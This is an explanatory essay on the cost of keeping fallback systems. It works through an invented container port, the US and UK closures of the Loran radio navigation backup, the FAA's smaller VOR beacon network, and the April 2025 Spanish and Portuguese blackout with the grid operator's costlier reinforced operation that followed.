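# Fallback systems that are too costly to keep running, and the resilience of infrastructure that depends on AI

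## What a fallback is and what it costs to keep one

A fallback is a second, different way of delivering a service, kept for when the usual way fails. Examples include paper forms for when a hospital's computer system fails, radio beacons for when satellite navigation is unavailable, and clerks who can decide benefit claims by hand. Automation makes fallbacks harder to keep because it usually replaces the staff and equipment that could serve as one, and keeping them means paying for something that produces nothing on an ordinary day. As artificial intelligence (AI) spreads into transport, medicine and public administration, the same problem affects work that until recently only people could do.

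In an invented container port, software decides which crane unloads which ship, where each container goes in the yard and which lorry collects it. Clerks used to do this with radios and printed yard plans. In the first year of automation, the port keeps twelve of them on other duties and has them run the port by hand for one full day every quarter. At that point they can handle about 40% of normal traffic. In the second year, the port moves the practice days into a classroom because working by hand delays ships. In the third year, four clerks retire and nobody replaces them. In the fourth, the port stops printing the yard plans, which nobody has looked at for months. Each saving looks sensible to the manager who makes it, because the software has run without a serious fault. The emergency plan still has a page headed "manual operation". When the software fails in the sixth year, the eight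 remaining clerks have not worked a ship by hand for more than four years, and without printed plans none of them knows where anything in the yard is.

### Fallbacks, spares and safe stops

The scheduling software is the port's primary system, the one that normally does the work. A second server running the same software would be a spare, which engineers distinguish from a fallback. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Amazon Web Services engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes failover as repeating the activity on another copy of the system, and fallback as using a different mechanism to get the same result. His everyday example of a fallback is airport staff writing flight information on whiteboards when the display boards go out. The whiteboards are hard to read and update, and staff will copy some gate numbers wrongly, but they are used because passengers still need to find their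 planes.

An identical spare works well against random faults such as a burnt-out component, but not against a design mistake, because both copies contain it. The Ariane 5 rocket had this problem on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with the same hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss of the rocket to one number conversion in that software, which had no protection against a value outside the expected range. The specification required each unit to shut down its processor on any such error, because the programme's engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which a spare can handle. According to the Board's findings in an extract hosted by Universität Bielefeld, the standby unit shut down first and the active one about 0.05 seconds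 later, for the same reason. Both units were physically healthy, and the Board pointed out that they could have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's attitude. That would have been a fallback in the sense used here, because it would have provided poorer information, obtained another way, instead of none.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which here means one event or fault that disables both the primary system and its fallback. The standard remedy is "diversity", which the 2022 safety and security glossary of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes as having two or more independent systems for the same function that differ in some important way, such as working principle, manufacturer or design team. A fallback has some diversity by definition, but rarely as much as its owners assume. The port clerks' radios may run off the same power supply as the servers, and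 a yard plan printed from a corrupted database will be corrupted too.

A fail-safe stops the system in a harmless state, as when a lift halts between floors or a signal turns red. This removes the danger but, unlike a fallback, doesn't keep the service running. That is enough for some services. A port that stops for an hour only loses money. But an aircraft in flight has no harmless state to stop in, and a hospital that stops dispensing drugs will put patients in danger within the day.

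Full duplication means keeping a second complete system that can immediately take over the entire load. It offers the best protection if the two systems are different enough, but it costs about as much as providing the service twice. Operators keep fallbacks instead mainly because they can't or won't pay for full duplication.

### Hot, warm and cold

Standby arrangements also differ in how much is already in place when the primary system fails. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the usual grades for computer facilities in its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010). A cold site has space, power, telecommunications connections and environmental controls, but no computers. It is the cheapest to maintain but may take a long time to equip. A warm site holds some or all of the hardware and software. A hot site has everything in place, including support staff,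 and can start quickly. NIST also lists the mirrored site, which is technically identical to the primary and copies it in real time. NIST ranks this full duplication as the most expensive choice.

A warm site can mislead more easily than the other grades, because an organisation that has one can truthfully report having a backup site even though the site is not ready to take over. Under the definitions used by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, a warm site still needs extra personnel, equipment, supplies, software or customisation before it becomes active, and it cannot run all systems at once.

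The same grades apply reasonably well to people. A clerk who works one manual shift a week counts as hot, and a retired clerk whose phone number is on file counts as cold. The invented port's fallback cooled by a grade or two over five years, though nobody decided to let that happen.

### What an operator pays, and for what

A fallback has two costs. The standing cost is the yearly expense of keeping it ready, whether or not anyone uses it, and includes wages, rent, maintenance and practice days. The activation cost is the expense of switching to the fallback and running it once. Commercial standby sites price the two separately, and NIST advises customers to settle both in the contract. The standing fees cover maintenance and testing, while the activation fees cover declaring a disaster and each day of occupancy. Budget cuts nearly always fall on the standing cost, since nothing is spent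 on activation until something breaks.

In return the operator gets coverage and readiness. Coverage is the share of the normal load that the fallback can carry. It can depend on how many other organisations need the same fallback at once. NIST warns that several organisations may rent the same standby site from one vendor, and that the site may be unable to take them all if a disaster hits enough of them together. Coverage over a whole failure also depends on how quickly the fallback starts. In a 24-hour failure, a fallback that carries 80% of the load but needs twelve hours to start handles the same total load as one that carries 40% from the first minute.

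Readiness is the probability that the fallback works when the operator calls on it. Operators build readiness through practice and maintenance, and they can lose much of it before anyone notices. According to the IAEA glossary, a failure in a backup may not show until someone tests the backup or the main system fails. This is why it matters how often operators test.

### A test for keeping one

These quantities fit into one inequality. A fallback is worth its cost when

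f × D × L × c × p > H + f × A

where

- f is the number of failures of the primary system per year,
- D is the length of a failure in hours,
- L is the loss per hour without any service,
- c is coverage and p is readiness,
- H is the standing cost per year and A the activation cost.

The left side is the loss that the fallback prevents in an average year, and the right side is what the operator spends on it in an average year. This is plain expected-value arithmetic. Its nearest published relative is probably NIST's "cost balance point", for which a planner draws the cost of disruption, rising with time, and the cost of recovery, which is higher the faster the recovery has to be, and looks for the point where the curves cross. (The crossing is a rough guide. The cheapest plan is the one that minimises the sum of the two costs, and that need not be where they are equal.)

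Now put invented numbers on the invented port. The software fails once in five years, so f = 0.2, and each failure lasts 24 hours at a loss of $500,000 an hour. The clerks can carry 40% of the traffic and there is a 90% chance that the arrangement works on the day. Keeping them ready costs $600,000 a year, and each activation costs $200,000. Without any fallback, the port's failures cost $2.4 million in an average year. The fallback prevents $864,000 of that and costs $640,000, so the port should keep it. The margin isn't large, and modest changes to the inputs can erase it:

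| Invented case | Loss prevented per year | Cost per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $864,000 | $640,000 | +$224,000 |
| Practice cut by $200,000, readiness falls to 0.5 | $480,000 | $440,000 | +$40,000 |
| Operator bears only half the loss | $432,000 | $640,000 | −$208,000 |
| Operator bears half the loss and cuts practice | $240,000 | $440,000 | −$200,000 |
| One failure in ten years instead of five | $432,000 | $620,000 | −$188,000 |
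| A third of failures also disable the fallback | $576,000 | $640,000 | −$64,000 |

Cutting $200,000 from practice reduces the benefit by $384,000. The accounts record the saving, but the lost benefit isn't recorded anywhere. The fallback still narrowly passes the test, so a manager who asks only whether it is worth having will conclude that it is.

Suppose next that half of the loss falls on shippers, hauliers and shops with empty shelves. The port then sees a benefit of $432,000 against a cost of $640,000 and drops the fallback, although society as a whole would keep it. If a regulator simply orders the port to have a manual fallback, correct calculation, as well as neglect, can lead the port to keep one that exists only on paper. Cutting practice saves the port $200,000 and adds $192,000 to its expected losses, so it comes out $8,000 ahead by keeping the clerks on the payroll and letting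 their skills fade.

The failure rate is the least reliable input. With these figures the port breaks even at about one failure in seven years, and no operator can tell that rate from one in five using only a few years of records. If failures arrive at random at a rate of 0.2 a year, there is a 37% chance that five years pass without one. The port would then have spent $3 million on a fallback it never used, even though the spending was right. I would not trust the inequality to settle a close case, but it does show how much the answer depends on the estimated failure rate.

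Here p is the probability that the fallback is ready when the primary system has just failed, which a drill on a calm day can't measure. If the clerks succeed in 90% of drills, but a third of the events that stop the software also cut the power to their radios, then p is 0.6 and the fallback fails the test. It would be sensible to buy batteries for the radios before dismissing the clerks.

### The case against fallbacks

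The inequality doesn't account for the harm a fallback can do when it fails. Most of Gabrielson's article for Amazon argues that fallbacks in large software systems can do such harm. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site began to show up-to-date shipping speeds for every product. The data came from a supply chain database too slow for the site's traffic, so engineers put a cache (a local store of recent answers) on each web server. They also added a fallback that made the server query the database directly if its cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole site went down, and fulfilment centres stopped worldwide because the warehouses used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

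Amazon concludes from this that engineers do better to spend the money on making the primary system more reliable, because bugs in rarely used code go unnoticed for years until the code first runs, in the worst conditions. The port's figures lend this some support. If $640,000 a year could halve the software's failure rate, it would prevent $1.2 million in losses, a much better return than the clerks provide. A fallback that passes the cost test is better than nothing, but there may be better ways to spend the money.

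Still, the advice suits some operators better than others. Amazon can keep many copies of a service running constantly and replace a weak database with a strong one. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model from a supplier has no such control over how often the model fails, and even a more reliable model sometimes fails. Gabrielson himself calls the airport whiteboards necessary. Where a fallback is essential, Amazon's rule is to exercise it in production as often as possible, until it behaves as predictably as the normal mode. This suggests that an operator should either do all the work of keeping a fallback ready or not claim to have one.

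### A fallback as an option

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The holder pays a premium for it and may never use it. A fallback works the same way. Its standing cost is the premium, its activation cost is the exercise price, and the loss it avoids is the payoff. Going unused doesn't make a fallback a waste, just as fire insurance isn't wasted because the house didn't burn down.

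The option view also includes the value of waiting, which the yearly test leaves out. Suppose the port thinks its software is equally likely to fail once in five years or once in twenty, and expects an engineering review to determine which in two years. At the average of the two rates, the fallback loses $85,000 a year, so by the yearly test the port should close it. But keeping it for the two years costs an expected $170,000, and if the review then finds the higher rate, the port still has a fallback worth $224,000 a year that it could not have got back after closing it. A 50% chance of that benefit over the following ten years is worth $1.12 million, before discounting. The argument depends on closure being hard to reverse. If the port could rehire and retrain its clerks in a month, it should close the fallback now and rebuild it if the review finds the higher rate.

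Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations which withdraw an AI system often assume the old human capability will return by itself, even though the skilled staff have left with their unwritten knowledge and the remaining workflows have been built around the AI. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. In one of its two cases, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, Frimpong concedes that any lasting effect on the company's recruiters is inference. The mechanism is still plausible, and it marks the main difference between a fallback and a financial option, which has a fixed expiry date. A fallback is worth something only while its owner can use it, and that ability can end on the day an experienced clerk retires, even if the owner is still paying for the fallback every month.

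The classic account of how human fallbacks decay is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, just when a fault in the plant calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone thrown into an emergency doesn't have that time, which is the trouble the port's clerks had with the yard. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills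 from their manual days that their successors would never acquire. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. In terms of the cost test, a fall in f raises the H required to hold p steady, so better automation makes the fallback both less often needed and harder to maintain.

Bainbridge thought a process should shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap, so that the operator doesn't have to take over. Where the process must keep running, she suggested that operators control it by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't possible, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She drew on the operator studies of her time and didn't measure how fast skill fades. Her paper also concerns people controlling physical processes in real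 time, so we would need evidence from other jobs to know how far it applies to them, such as a doctor reading a scan or an official checking a claim.

### Four questions to ask of a lost fallback

When a service fails and its fallback is missing or weak, checking whether someone cut the fallback to save money requires asking what it cost to keep, who cut it, how much it carried during the failure, and whether cost was the cause. The cost matters because it was reasonable to drop a fallback that cost far more than its expected benefit, even if the service failed the following week. Who made the decision matters because an operator, a regulator and a legislature bear different shares of the loss. How much the fallback carried during the failure is the only good check on the coverage and readiness that the plan claimed for it.

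The question about cause is the easiest to get wrong, because money can appear in the record of almost any decision, even when it wasn't the reason for it. Ariane 5 had no backup that could survive a software error mainly because its engineers assumed such errors would not happen. Spending more on identical spares would only have added a third unit with the same fault. Amazon gave up most of its software fallbacks because it judged them dangerous. An operator may also drop a fallback because the equipment is obsolete, or may never have had one that worked.

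## Radio navigation: one backup to satellites shut down, another kept at a smaller size

Most ships and aircraft find their position by satellite, and many fixed networks get their timing from the same signals. The United States had two older ground-based radio systems that could have served as backups. It closed one, Loran-C, in 2010 and is shrinking the other, a network of radio beacons for aircraft called VOR, to a size it plans to keep. The UK shut down a newer version of Loran in 2015 and is now paying to start again.

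### Position and time from a faint signal

The American Global Positioning System (GPS) is one of several global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS, which all work in much the same way. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would fix its position if its own clock were perfect, but a clock error of a millionth of a second puts every distance out by 300 metres. So the receiver uses at least four satellites and solves four equations of the form

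measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

for its three coordinates and its clock error. The solution also corrects the clock, so anyone with a cheap receiver gets very accurate time.

This is why equipment that never moves came to depend on GPS. *Update on eLoran* (2010), by the General Lighthouse Authorities, which run the lighthouses of the UK and Ireland, lists telecommunications, power distribution, finance and transport among the sectors that depend on it. On an airliner, a GPS failure can also disrupt the terrain warning system, satellite communications and clocks, according to *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025), a briefing by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The failure also stops the automatic position reports that controllers use to keep aircraft apart.

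Satellite navigation signals are easy to overpower. They start out about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and travel more than 20,000 km (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, CNN). A transmitter of the same power 20 km away is a thousand times closer, so its signal arrives about a million times stronger. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, while spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position or time. The lighthouse authorities warned in 2010 that more satellites would not help, because cheap jammers already blocked the American, Russian and European systems together. A second satellite system is therefore more like Ariane 5's identical standby unit, which failed from the same error as the active one, than like a fallback.

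### How Loran works

Loran-C ground stations sent out pulses in a fixed order. A receiver measured the difference between the arrival times of pulses from two stations, which placed it somewhere on a curve called a hyperbola. A third station gave a second hyperbola, and the receiver was where the two crossed. The Coast Guard put the accuracy at better than a quarter of a nautical mile, or about 460 metres, which was enough to get a ship to a harbour but too imprecise to guide it in.

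The improved version, eLoran, synchronizes every transmitter to official time and adds reference stations near ports, which measure local errors so receivers can correct for them. Both versions use powerful signals at about 100 kHz, with a wavelength of about 3 km. Broadcasting well at that frequency takes a very tall mast, so a van-mounted jammer can't block Loran over a wide area. Loran therefore differed from satellite navigation in a way that a second satellite system does not, which gave it the diversity a backup needs.

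### The American closure

President Obama singled out Loran-C as outdated in his fiscal 2010 budget and requested no money for it, according to Maritime Professional's *CG to Terminate t Loran-C* (2010). An appropriations act he signed on 28 October 2009 allowed Loran-C to be shut down if the Coast Guard certified that this would not harm safety at sea and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need the stations as a backup to GPS. Both did so within ten weeks.

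The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) gave the reasons for closing all 24 stations. The armed forces and the transport sector no longer required Loran-C, only "a small segment of the population" used it, and it was not designed as a backup for GPS as a whole. The Department of Transportation had found that travellers had enough other aids. Users who needed accurate time could buy an atomic clock or a good crystal oscillator and connect it to an official time source.

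Officials expected to save $190 million over several years by shutting down Loran. FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, called the figure dubious in *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) because it left out the cost of demolishing the stations and cleaning up the sites. FPRI also cited reports by the FAA, the Government Accountability Office, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Coast Guard that gave reasons to keep Loran. The government had spent $160 million over ten years on partly modernising the stations, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*. The U.S. Coast Guard (2010) had also considered automating the stations and handing them to another agency to deploy eLoran.

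The official case for closing Loran was weakest on precise time. Homeland Security had not yet decided whether critical infrastructure needed a single national backup for it. The Coast Guard answered that the department could finish studying the question without Loran on the air. It could, but closing the stations first removed the cheapest way to provide a backup if the study found that one was needed. The option argument from the invented port applies here if it applies anywhere, because masts and trained crews are slow to replace.

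### The British closure

The UK's system was newer and depended on transmitters in other countries. In 2013 the lighthouse authorities switched on eLoran for ships around Dover. Trinity House's *UK switches on GPS backup in the English Channel* (2013) described this as the first of up to seven installations along the east coast. By late 2014 the authorities were running a prototype service using the transmitter at Anthorn, in north-west England, and eight others abroad. MarineLink's *Ejde Loran Station Shut Down on Faroe Islands* (2015) lists four in Norway, two in France, and one each in Germany and the Faroe Islands.

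All eight stations went off the air on 31 December 2015. France and Norway had found too few users to justify the expense, according to *Loran Off Air In Most of Europe* (2016) by the RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS. The British and Irish service stopped the same day because it could not give a position without the French and Norwegian signals, according to Irish Lights' notice to mariners, *eLORAN Trial Discontinued* (2015). A Loran receiver needs three stations to find its position, and only Anthorn was left. Anthorn stayed on the air and could still distribute time. However, a lighthouse authorities' briefing warned that it would also lose its link to official time unless someone arranged another. Owczarek quoted the briefing to a mailing list of clock specialists in *End of Loran-C in Europe confirmed* (2015).

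### The beacons that the FAA kept

An aircraft's receiver uses the signal from a VOR beacon to work out the aircraft's bearing from the station, and pilots can cross a continent by flying from one beacon to the next. The FAA counted 967 of these beacons in its *Proposed Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2011), with more than 80% past their economic life. It estimated that running them cost over $110 million a year and that replacing them all would cost over $1 billion. Because routes were moving to satellite navigation, the agency proposed keeping only a "Minimum Operational Network", with enough beacons for an aircraft to land safely after a GPS failure.

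It then worked backwards from the service it wanted to guarantee. Under the criteria in the FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), a beacon stays if it

- helps aircraft reach and land at a designated airport within 100 nautical miles (185 km) of any point in the contiguous United States,
- helps give unbroken signal from 5,000 feet above the ground,
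- marks a route through the high terrain of the western mountains, where the FAA keeps most beacons,
- serves flights arriving from overseas, or
- serves the military.

Fewer beacons can do this partly because the FAA is extending the range at which it approves their use. At 5,000 feet, the approved radius grows from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which triples the area one beacon covers. Aircraft need no new equipment.

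A pilot who loses GPS above 5,000 feet can therefore tune in a beacon and either fly on through the affected area or divert to one of 194 designated airports, which have landing procedures that need neither GPS nor radar. The network has gaps at lower altitudes. *VOR Minimum Operational Network*, published by the American private pilots' association AOPA, notes that parts of the rural West also fall outside the 100-mile guarantee because the old network never provided it there either.

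By July 2025 the FAA had closed 200 of the 302 beacons on its closure list, and it planned to keep 594. It originally planned to finish the closures by 2020 and now expects to finish in 2030. At the 2011 average running cost of about $114,000 a beacon per year, the smaller network would cost roughly $68 million a year, and closing all 302 beacons would save about $34 million a year. These estimates are rough because they ignore inflation and the cost of replacing old equipment.

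Coverage also depends on the equipment aircraft carry. US rules require airlines and other commercial operators that navigate by GPS to carry a second system that works without it. Private aircraft with WAAS, a correction service that makes GPS more reliable, don't need an alternative. Yet the FAA keeps the VOR network mainly for aircraft that lack the airlines' more advanced backup, many of which are private. A private pilot can legally fly with WAAS and no VOR receiver, but then cannot use any of the 594 beacons. Pilots' skill is another weak point. The FAA urges pilots to keep practising VOR landings and warns them not to load the procedure into their GPS when they do.

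The airlines' backup, also unfinished, calculates position from distances to ground stations combined with readings from onboard motion sensors. The FAA had built 17 of 126 planned new stations by July 2025. It expects to build the last by 2035 and told pilots that for now "there is no complete backup for GPS".

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). The service links the rise to Russia's war in Ukraine. It recorded 379 cases from January to April 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. Finland had 1,704 cases in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026 alone, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), which cites CNN. Hunt cites a Swiss researcher who runs a tracking site and estimates that about 900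 flights a day are affected worldwide.

Crews have coped by using the older systems. One pilot told Hunt that he and his colleagues sometimes silence false terrain alarms, disconnect clocks from GPS and rely on ground-based aids "like it's the 1970s". Latvia's civil aviation agency says that flights remain safe because aircraft carry several navigation systems. But these systems are not fully separate from GPS, because false signals can spread from the GPS receiver to other instruments. The FAA warns that false signals may also affect the distance-based backup on larger aircraft. An Azerbaijan Airlines crash in Kazakhstan in December 2024 killed 38 people. According to Mondo, the crew had lost GPS while trying to land in fog, and interference kept them from landing where they had planned, though it was not the main cause of the crash.

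### The price of starting again

On 19 November 2025 the British government announced £155 million for more resilient navigation and timing, in *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. Of this, £71 million is to begin work on a national eLoran programme, but not complete it, and £68 million is for a network of ground-based clocks. Most of the rest will pay for monitoring interference.

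The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2025) expected a contract to build and run the transmitters to last from April 2027, more than eleven years after the closure, until the end of 2030. A separate military programme aims for a deployable system by April 2028, according to the UK government's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech* (2026). The country also needs receivers. A notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, offered £200,000 for prototype timing receivers and named the only supplier that was developing a suitable one.

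The government estimates that a 24-hour satellite outage would cause £1.4 billion in losses. If eLoran could prevent half of that, a 10% chance of one such outage during the system's life would roughly justify the £71 million, not counting any further building or running costs. However, the interference that authorities have recorded so far is regional and intermittent. It may get worse, but it hasn't yet reached the scale assumed in the £1.4 billion estimate.

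### Were the closures reasonable?

Officials were right that few people used Loran. A transmitter helps only those who own a receiver, so Loran's coverage, as the cost test defines it, was probably close to zero on the day it closed. But governments had helped to cause this. The US government spent years, under two administrations, deciding whether to keep Loran, and few shipowners or phone companies will buy equipment for a signal that may be shut off. Counting everyday users is also a poor way to value a backup. For commercial flights, the FAA avoided the problem of too few users by requiring operators to carry a second system.

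The claim that other backups would suffice has held up best in aviation. Keeping Loran would have changed little in Latvian airspace, since few airliners carried receivers for it. Ships are worse off. When the European transmitters closed, MarineLink reported that crews were using paper charts less and losing the skills needed to use them. For timing, it was reasonable to tell each user to buy a clock, but the £68 million for national clocks suggests that the British government no longer wants to rely on users' own clocks.

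The UK's lack of partners in 2015 was an obstacle that modest savings elsewhere could not have removed. The new programme avoids the need for partners by making the network "sovereign", which means paying for stations that France and Norway used to provide.

Cost mattered in both countries, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Loran-C cost less per year than the VOR beacons and the United States kept most of the beacons. The FAA is responsible for the aircraft that would be stranded without them. The Coast Guard paid for the transmitters of Loran, which FPRI called "an orphan" in 2010, but their greatest value in a GPS failure might have been to telephone networks, power companies and banks, none of which contributed.

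## The Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025: a safer way of running the grid that cost more

Unlike Loran, which was a separate system that governments could switch off, an electricity grid gets much of its protection from power stations that also sell electricity. The grid operator must pay some of them to run when the market would leave them idle. Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten such units to keep the voltage steady on 28 April 2025. One broke down the evening before, and at 12:33 on the 28th mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the 49 experts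 whom ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had asked to investigate.

### Voltage and reactive power

In a European power grid, the current reverses direction 100 times a second. Lines and motors store a little energy in their electric and magnetic fields and give it back in every cycle. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive). Unlike active power, which is measured in megawatts, it does no useful work, but it strongly affects voltage. Equipment raises the voltage when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power, so voltages tend to be high on mild spring days when people use little electricity. The effect is mostly local, so a power station in the north can do little about the voltage in Seville.

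Nuclear, gas, coal and large hydroelectric stations have rotating generators whose rotors are electromagnets. Automatic controls adjust the current in the rotor, which changes how much reactive power the generator supplies or absorbs. Spanish rules required these conventional stations to provide dynamic voltage control, absorbing more reactive power as the grid's voltage rose.

Solar farms and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through electronics that can do the same job. According to the Spanish government's report of June 2025, they had been able to do it for years, but the rules neither required nor allowed it. They ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. A solar farm that absorbs 20 MVAr while producing 100 MW will absorb only 10 MVAr at 50 MW, regardless of the voltage. When solar output falls quickly, the farms absorb less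 reactive power, and the lines supply more of it because they are carrying less power. Both effects raise the voltage.

The operator has its own equipment too, mainly shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Control-room staff switched them by hand, and each one is either fully on or fully off.

### Why gas plants stay off when power is cheap

The owner of a gas plant needs a price that covers the fuel it burns. The average day-ahead price for 28 April was €18.50 per megawatt-hour, compared with €58.60 in 2024, and prices around midday were zero or negative. Most gas plants stay off at such prices, and their generators cannot control voltage when they aren't turning.

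After the market closes each day, the operator therefore checks whether the resulting mix of plants is safe and orders any changes needed, a process known in Spain as "technical constraints". Plants ordered to run receive the price they bid. In 2025 that price averaged €165 per megawatt-hour, about two and a half times the market average of €65, according to Red Eléctrica (2026). The grid needs these plants most on sunny days with weak demand, when their owners have the least market incentive to run them.

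On 28 April, it mattered a great deal whether a gas plant was already running or switched off. In the terms used earlier for computer sites, a running plant is a hot standby for voltage control, while one that is switched off is at best a warm standby.

### From the evening before to 12:32

The operator had scheduled ten units for dynamic voltage control, three nuclear and seven gas-fired. They were spread across the country, with two in the south-west. At 19:47 on 27 April, one of the south-western units dropped out with a fault that would last until the end of the 29th. The Spanish government found that the operator responded at 20:36 by keeping another unit connected, but only from midnight to 2:00 to control voltage in Andalusia, and from 8:00 to 9:00 as reserve power. The operator did not replace the missing unit for the middle of the day, when solar output in the south-west would be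 high.

Voltages began to swing unusually widely at about 10:30. Solar output had dropped although the sun was still climbing. The government's most plausible explanation was that the short-term market price had fallen to about −€10 per megawatt-hour, so producers could earn money by switching off.

Just after noon the grid began to oscillate, with groups of generators speeding up and slowing down against one another. There were two large episodes, at 12:03 and 12:19. The operator damped them by connecting more lines and cutting exports to France, as its procedure with the French operator requires. Both measures reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage. The operator also disconnected reactors after each episode, because the voltage had dipped too low during the oscillations.

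At about 12:18 the grid operator asked the owners of conventional plants, mainly in the south, how soon they could connect. The quickest needed an hour and a half, and the operator scheduled it to connect at 14:00. Between 12:26 and 12:28 the operator connected five reactors, and the voltage fell back for a few minutes.

### The collapse

The voltage began to climb again at 12:32. Over the next 48 seconds large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a study that draws on the official data, and their absorption of reactive power fell with it. Some small rooftop and distributed units also disconnected. The rest took 33 seconds:

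| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar power disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | Mainland Spain and Portugal have no power |

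The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage on the nearby 400 kV grid jumped from 418 to about 424 kV. Both values were within the legal limits, and the Spanish government thought the site's protection equipment may have acted too early. The higher voltage then tripped other plants. Each renewable plant that tripped stopped supplying power and absorbing reactive power at the same time, so every trip was a small common-cause failure that made the next one more likely.

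Spain's grid had little room for voltage to rise. Its upper limit for normal operation was 435 kV, while Portugal's was 420 kV. Power stations disconnect automatically above 440 kV, according to CGCOII (2025), a Spanish engineers' association, so plants in Spain had a margin of 5 kV, compared with 20 kV in the rest of Europe. The Granada trip alone changed the local voltage by more than 5 kV.

The remaining defences were too slow or suited to a different emergency. About 58% of the capacity of Spain's reactors was connected at 12:32, and staff could not switch on the rest in time. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to save the grid, did operate, but it is meant for a shortage of power. It can make excessive voltage worse because it unloads the lines further. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) reports from the panel's full findings that manual control was too slow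 in the last 38 seconds, and that only dynamic control could have limited the voltage. The extra gas plant provided no coverage because it was still almost an hour and a half from connecting.

### Reinforced operation and its cost

Since 30 April 2025 the operator, Red Eléctrica, has run the grid more cautiously, in what it calls "reinforced operation". Broadly, it keeps more than twenty gas plants ready, according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica estimates the cost of reinforcing the electrical system* (2025). Red Eléctrica estimates in *‘Reinforced’ scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs* (2025) that this cost €422 million from May to October 2025, or 2.34% of the total cost of the electricity system. For a household using 300 kWh a month on the regulated tariff, the cost was about 3 cents a day in October.

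The consultancy PwC put the cost at about 10 cents a day, or €3 a month, for households on the same tariff. It appears to attribute most of the rise in constraint costs since the year before to reinforced operation. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, calls comparisons with 2024 misleading because the grid keeps changing. That objection has some force, since the bill for all technical constraints was rising long before the blackout, from €724 million in 2021 to €2,057 million in 2024. It reached €3,347 million in 2025. If reinforced operation cost as much in November and December as in the average month before them, it accounted for about €560 million of the 2025 total, or a sixth. This fits Red Eléctrica's statement in July 2026 that it was only a minor part.

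The cost also tends to be concentrated in the hours when electricity on the market is cheapest, so a factory that moves its work to those hours can lose much of the saving. EY, another consultancy, found periods in 2026 when the cost of operating services was more than 150 times the market price, though a market price close to zero makes any such ratio large.

At the 2025 rate, running the grid more cautiously would cost roughly €840 million a year. If this prevented one blackout like that of April 2025 every ten years, each blackout would have to cost €8.4 billion for the spending to break even. If it prevented one every thirty years, each would have to cost about €25 billion. Nobody can estimate the frequency well from a single event, and these figures leave out deaths and injuries. Even so, keeping gas plants running seems an expensive way to control voltage if a cheaper method would work.

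There are cheaper ways to make the grid safer. A revised rule, Operating Procedure 7.4, now lets renewable plants control voltage by following a target instead of a fixed ratio. By July 2026 plants with a combined capacity of 26 GW were providing the service under it, including 11 GW of renewables, cogeneration and waste. But only 17% of Spain's generating plants had applied and qualified, and a further revision in June 2026 raised the payment to attract more. The government has also approved €615 million of grid investment to make the system more resilient and reduce costs, according to the energy ministry (MITECO) notice *EL GOBIERNO APRUEBA LA TERCERA MODIFICACIÓN DE ASPECTOS PUNTALES DE LA PLANIFICACIÓN*. Red Eléctrica expects new equipment in the grid plan to cut the cost of constraints by around 15%, or €500 million a year based on the 2025 bill. If the €615 million is for the same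 equipment, it would pay for itself in little more than a year.

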